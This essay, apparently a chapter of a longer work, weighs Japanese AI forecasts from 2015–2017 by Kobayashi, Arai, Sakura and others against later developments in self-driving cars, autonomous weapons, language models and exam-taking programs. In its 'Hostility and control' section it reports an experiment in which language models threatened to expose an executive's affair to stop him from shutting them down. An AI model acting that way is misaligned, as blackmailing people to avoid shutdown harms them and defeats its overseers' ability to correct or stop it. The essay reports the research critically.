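Matsuo's forecast therefore failed for the country as a whole, although the training he called for was useful and one company showed that it could be done. Kobayashi judged the situation of 2015 better, but his remedy suited the period that was ending. In 2012 three people with good judgement and two graphics processors could change the field. A leading language model now takes a large team and many thousands of processors, and a researcher's broader outlook cannot replace them. In December 2025 Japanese newspapers reported that the government planned to spend about ¥1 trillion over five years on a home-grown AI model, and that SoftBank and Preferred Networks were among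 the companies involved. That is more than seventeen times the original budget of the Fifth Generation project, without adjusting for inflation, but a small fraction of what American companies invest in a single year.

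## What Kobayashi expected of deep learning, and what happened

When *AIの衝撃* appeared in March 2015, AI was still a minor subject in the Japanese press. In 2014 the morning edition of the Nikkei, Japan's leading business newspaper, printed 107 articles containing the word for AI (人工知能), about two a week. The number rose to 1,096 in 2016, the year of AlphaGo's victory, and to 2,199 in 2018, about six a day. The economist Isao Yamamoto gives these counts in his introduction to *人工知能と経済* ("Artificial Intelligence and the Economy", 2019). Use of AI by companies grew more slowly than press coverage, and Yamamoto cites a government survey of September 2017 in which only 14.1% of firms used it.

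The book's subtitle, "Is Artificial Intelligence the Enemy of Humanity?", suited readers who were new to the subject. The closest thing to an answer from that year is Kobayashi's statement to NIRA a few months later, which amounts to "no". He expected AI to make existing products intelligent and so revive industries that had stopped growing. He did not mention hostile machines. The danger he named was that people would put AI into weapons.

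This mixture of hope and caution was common. In *AIをどう見るか* ("How Do People See AI?"), Kumon and Haki (2016) sorted essays on thinking machines by 192 contributors to the American website Edge.org. They rated 35% of the views as optimistic about AI's effect on society and 13% as pessimistic, but 31% favoured caution in developing or using it.

### Robots, televisions and cars

Kobayashi named cleaning robots, smart televisions and phone assistants as products that already contained AI, and expected self-driving cars, drones and care robots to follow. Most of these products became more capable, but this did not reliably revive the companies that made them. Toshiba, his former employer, sold its household appliance business to a Chinese company in 2016 and its television business to another in 2018. iRobot, the American maker of the Roomba cleaning robot, filed for bankruptcy in December 2025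 after losing ground to cheaper Chinese rivals.

Care robots have been the biggest disappointment. In a 2019 national survey, only about one in ten Japanese care homes had introduced any. In 2025 researchers at Waseda University demonstrated a robot that could roll a person onto one side, but did not expect such machines to be ready for nursing until about 2030. Lifting a patient safely is much harder than recognising one in a picture. NIRA's foreword mentions the talking robot Pepper because it had just sold out within minutes, but it went out of production in 2020.

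Self-driving cars have done better, though they took longer than their makers promised. In *AIが人間を殺す日*, his 2017 book on AI in cars, medicine and weapons, Kobayashi foresaw the delay. Carmakers had aimed for full automation by 2020, and he thought they would miss the date because a self-driving car combines several kinds of AI that can contradict each other. Programmers write fixed rules for traffic law, such as stopping at a red light. Probability calculations estimate the positions of nearby cars and people from imperfect sensor readings. Deep learning identifies objects, such as telling a dog from a plastic bag in the wind.

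His example of a conflict is a roadworks site where a worker waves traffic past a red light and onto the wrong side of the road. The sensor data indicate that the lane between the cones is the only way through, but the programmed rules forbid it, so the car stops. Engineers cannot write a rule for every such case in advance. One solution he described was to let a person at a control centre take over.

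Waymo, a sister company of Google, now handles enough of these cases to run taxis without drivers. By April 2025 it was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week in American cities. It keeps people in reserve, as Kobayashi expected, but they advise the car's software and do not steer. But in December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put traffic lights out of action, and so many cars requested help at once that some blocked junctions while they waited. Waymo suspended the service.

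Kobayashi was more critical of partly automated cars. In May 2016 a Tesla using the Autopilot system drove under a lorry in Florida, killing its driver. The American road safety agency NHTSA found no defect, because Tesla had told drivers about the system's limits. The agency also reported that Tesla's crash rate had fallen by 40% after the introduction of automatic steering. Kobayashi objected that Tesla's advertising had encouraged drivers to trust Autopilot too much. He added that passing control back and forth could leave them unsure whether they or the car had it.

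Later events support his criticism. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars because NHTSA had concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. In August 2025 a Florida jury held the company partly responsible for another death. Kobayashi also warned that falling behind in self-driving technology could devastate Japan's car industry, but that has not happened so far. Toyota was still the world's largest carmaker in 2025.

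### Weapons that choose their targets

In 2015 Kobayashi said that weapons choosing their own targets were close to practical use. Simple ones already existed, such as Israel's Harpy, a drone from the 1990s that searches for radar stations and dives into them. He included it in his 2017 list of weapons already in service. But the Harpy finds a radar by its signal. Telling a soldier from a farmer on video is much harder, and deep learning made that seem possible.

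In the 2017 book, Kobayashi also explained more exactly how AI differs from earlier military inventions. Those inventions, from the catapult to the nuclear missile, mostly increased a weapon's force or range, while commanders and soldiers still chose the target. AI can take over that choice. The US Defense Department had promised that people would remain responsible for attacks, but Kobayashi found its wording open to interpretation. Its directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" and does not say what level is appropriate.

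The war in Ukraine has brought such weapons much closer to everyday use. Both sides have used drones that follow a target by image recognition after jamming cuts the operator's radio link. A person has usually picked the target first, so these drones do not fully match Kobayashi's description, but the operator cannot call off the attack once the link is gone.

Kobayashi's general remedy was to keep people in control. In *AI 脅威論の正体と人と AI との共生* ("The Truth about AI Threat Arguments, and Coexistence between People and AI"), Satoshi Kurihara (栗原), an AI researcher at Keio University, gives a reason to doubt that this is enough. Kurihara compares groups of weapons with share-trading programs. Suppose all the programs sell when a price drops quickly, and a few also sell when words like "terrorism" suddenly multiply on Twitter. A burst of such messages makes those few sell, the price drops, and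 the others sell too. The market crashes although every program worked as designed.

Kurihara argues that weapons operating in groups could produce similar surprises even if a person pulls the trigger of each one. He mentions a video that a Chinese state company showed in 2018 of 119 drones flying together and surrounding a target. His comparison shows that testing each weapon separately cannot rule out an accident, though it doesn't show how likely one is.

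Kobayashi was right to expect little from international law. He told NIRA that the UN was trying to draw up a treaty banning autonomous weapons but that it had no real binding force. If anything, he overstated the UN's progress, because in 2015 governments were only holding informal expert meetings in Geneva. Those talks work by consensus, so a few governments can block a treaty. In December 2024, 166 countries voted in the UN General Assembly for further talks, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against, but the resolution was not binding. The UN Secretary-General had called for a binding treaty by 2026, but there was still none at the end of 2025, and the United States had joined the opponents in that year's vote.

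Kobayashi thought that without a binding treaty, ordinary people would have to keep watch and restrain the technology themselves. Thousands of Google employees tried this in 2018, protesting against a contract to analyse drone video for the US military. Google let the contract expire and pledged not to develop AI for weapons, but it dropped the pledge in February 2025.

### The missing language models

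In his statement to NIRA, Kobayashi did not mention programs that write prose or computer code. The statement is too short for the omission to prove anything about the book. In 2017 he discussed the limits of AI at greater length, writing that it was successful only at recognising patterns and might need several decades or more to acquire abilities such as insight, communication and empathy. GitHub's Copilot, which writes program code, came out four years later, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

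Kobayashi underestimated how far pattern recognition could go. A language model learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next piece of a word or sentence. To predict well, it has to pick up grammar, facts and the usual steps of an argument, because all of these affect what comes next. The same training therefore lets it answer questions and write programs.

The mistake also affected his predictions about jobs. He doubted the well-known forecasts by researchers at Oxford and Japan's Nomura Research Institute that within 10 to 20 years computers and robots could take over about half of the occupations studied. Instead, he expected losses in jobs that were mostly pattern recognition, and named drivers, loan officers, fund managers and radiologists. But the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had 55% more radiologists in 2025 than in 2016.

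Kobayashi thought fashion models' jobs were so safe from automation that the question was not worth discussing, since nobody would want to see clothes on a robot. He did not consider generated images. In 2025 the clothing company H&M began making digital copies of 30 models for its advertising, and American *Vogue* ran an advertisement featuring an AI-generated woman.

Noriko Arai had a stronger reason for expecting AI to struggle with language. She ran a project to build a program that could pass the University of Tokyo's entrance exam, Japan's hardest. She told NIRA that deep learning, which she likened to principal component analysis, could not capture meaning. A method limited to weighted sums would indeed fail. Suppose it gives each word a number, with a positive number for "good" and a negative one for "bad", and judges a phrase by the total. No single number works for "not", because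 it would have to be negative to make "not good" negative and positive to make "not bad" positive.

Extra layers solve this problem, as they do for the staircase lamp. Modern language models also adjust the numbers that represent each word according to the words around it, so "not" can have a different effect in each phrase.

Arai's exam project offers a practical test as well. Japanese schools compare results using a standardised score:

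50 + 10 × (candidate's mark − average mark) ÷ standard deviation.

The standard deviation measures how widely the marks are spread. If the average is 100 and the standard deviation is 20, a mark of 120 gives a score of 60, which is usually better than about 84% of candidates. In mid-2015 Arai's program scored around 50. She expected it to reach 53, and said that society's near future would depend on whether it passed 55 or came close to 60. The program scored 57.8 that November and 57.1 a year later, when the project gave up on getting it into the University of Tokyo.

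*Artificial Intelligence vs. Children Who Can't Read Textbooks* (Arai, 2018), which sold more than 300,000 copies, discussed the limits of AI and the poor reading skills of Japanese people. But in 2019 a newer program from the same project scored 64.1 on the English reading and writing paper of the national entrance exam. In 2025 the Tokyo company LifePrompt had OpenAI's o1 model answer that year's University of Tokyo exam. Cram-school teachers marked its answers, and it scored above the pass mark even for the stream that leads to medicine.

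Arai used AI's supposed inability to grasp meaning to predict what it would be unable to do, and that prediction failed. One can still argue that o1 does not understand what it writes in the way a person does, since philosophers disagree about what understanding requires and an exam cannot settle the question.

### Hostility and control

Osamu Sakura, a University of Tokyo scholar of science and society, came closest to directly answering the question in Kobayashi's subtitle. He told NIRA that machines would probably surpass people, but that this was no reason to assume they would become enemies. He said that cars already outran people and aircraft could fly, and that AI had beaten people at shogi (Japanese chess) and would soon beat them at Go, which it did within a year. He worried more about a small mistake causing a major accident, and about people following or rejecting the technology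 without deciding what they wanted from it.

Sakura was right that superior ability does not imply hostility, but a machine can act against people without hating them. In an experiment that Anthropic published in June 2025, language models handled email for an imaginary company. Some of them threatened to reveal an executive's affair to stop him from shutting them down, although nobody had told them to resist. Cars and aircraft do nothing comparable. The researchers had deliberately left the models few alternatives, so the experiment does not show how often models would make such threats in ordinary use.

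In 2017 Kobayashi thought that such dangers were very remote. He pointed out that the physicist Stephen Hawking and the businessman Elon Musk, who had warned about them, were not AI experts, and suggested that they might have wanted attention. He preferred the view of Andrew Ng, who compared fearing destruction by AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Kobayashi's argument about expertise has become much weaker since 2023, when Hinton began to give similar warnings.

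Kobayashi did take the threat of losing human control seriously. Steam engines and factory robots had automated physical work, he argued, but people still directed the machines. AI was beginning to take over the directing as well, and even its developers could not always explain its decisions. His main example was Deep Patient, a deep learning system at Mount Sinai hospital in New York. It used the records of about 76,000 patients to predict 78 diseases more accurately than other methods, but gave no reasons that a doctor could check.

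Kurihara objects that this problem is not special to AI, since no engineer understands all the code of a modern operating system either. He thinks people will increasingly have to rely on AI to monitor AI. His comparison is limited, because a programmer can trace a fault in an operating system to particular lines that somebody wrote for a purpose, while a neural network's behaviour depends on millions of weights that nobody chose individually and that researchers are still learning to interpret.

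Kobayashi contrasted Deep Patient with IBM's Watson, a medical advice system whose reasoning doctors could retrace. In 2015 Watson helped doctors at the University of Tokyo identify a rare form of leukaemia, and the patient recovered enough to leave hospital. Although it could explain its answers, Watson did not become the standard assistant IBM had hoped for, and the company sold much of its health business in 2022.

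The 2017 book was darker than the 2015 statement, though it was still about machines that recognise things and act on them. A student at Jeju National University in South Korea translated part of it for a master's thesis in 2018, saying that few books available there explained AI simply and also gave a proper warning about it. After ChatGPT appeared, Kobayashi turned to language models, and in 2023 he published *生成AI* ("Generative AI"), whose subtitle concerns how the technology behind ChatGPT will change business and unsettle human creativity.
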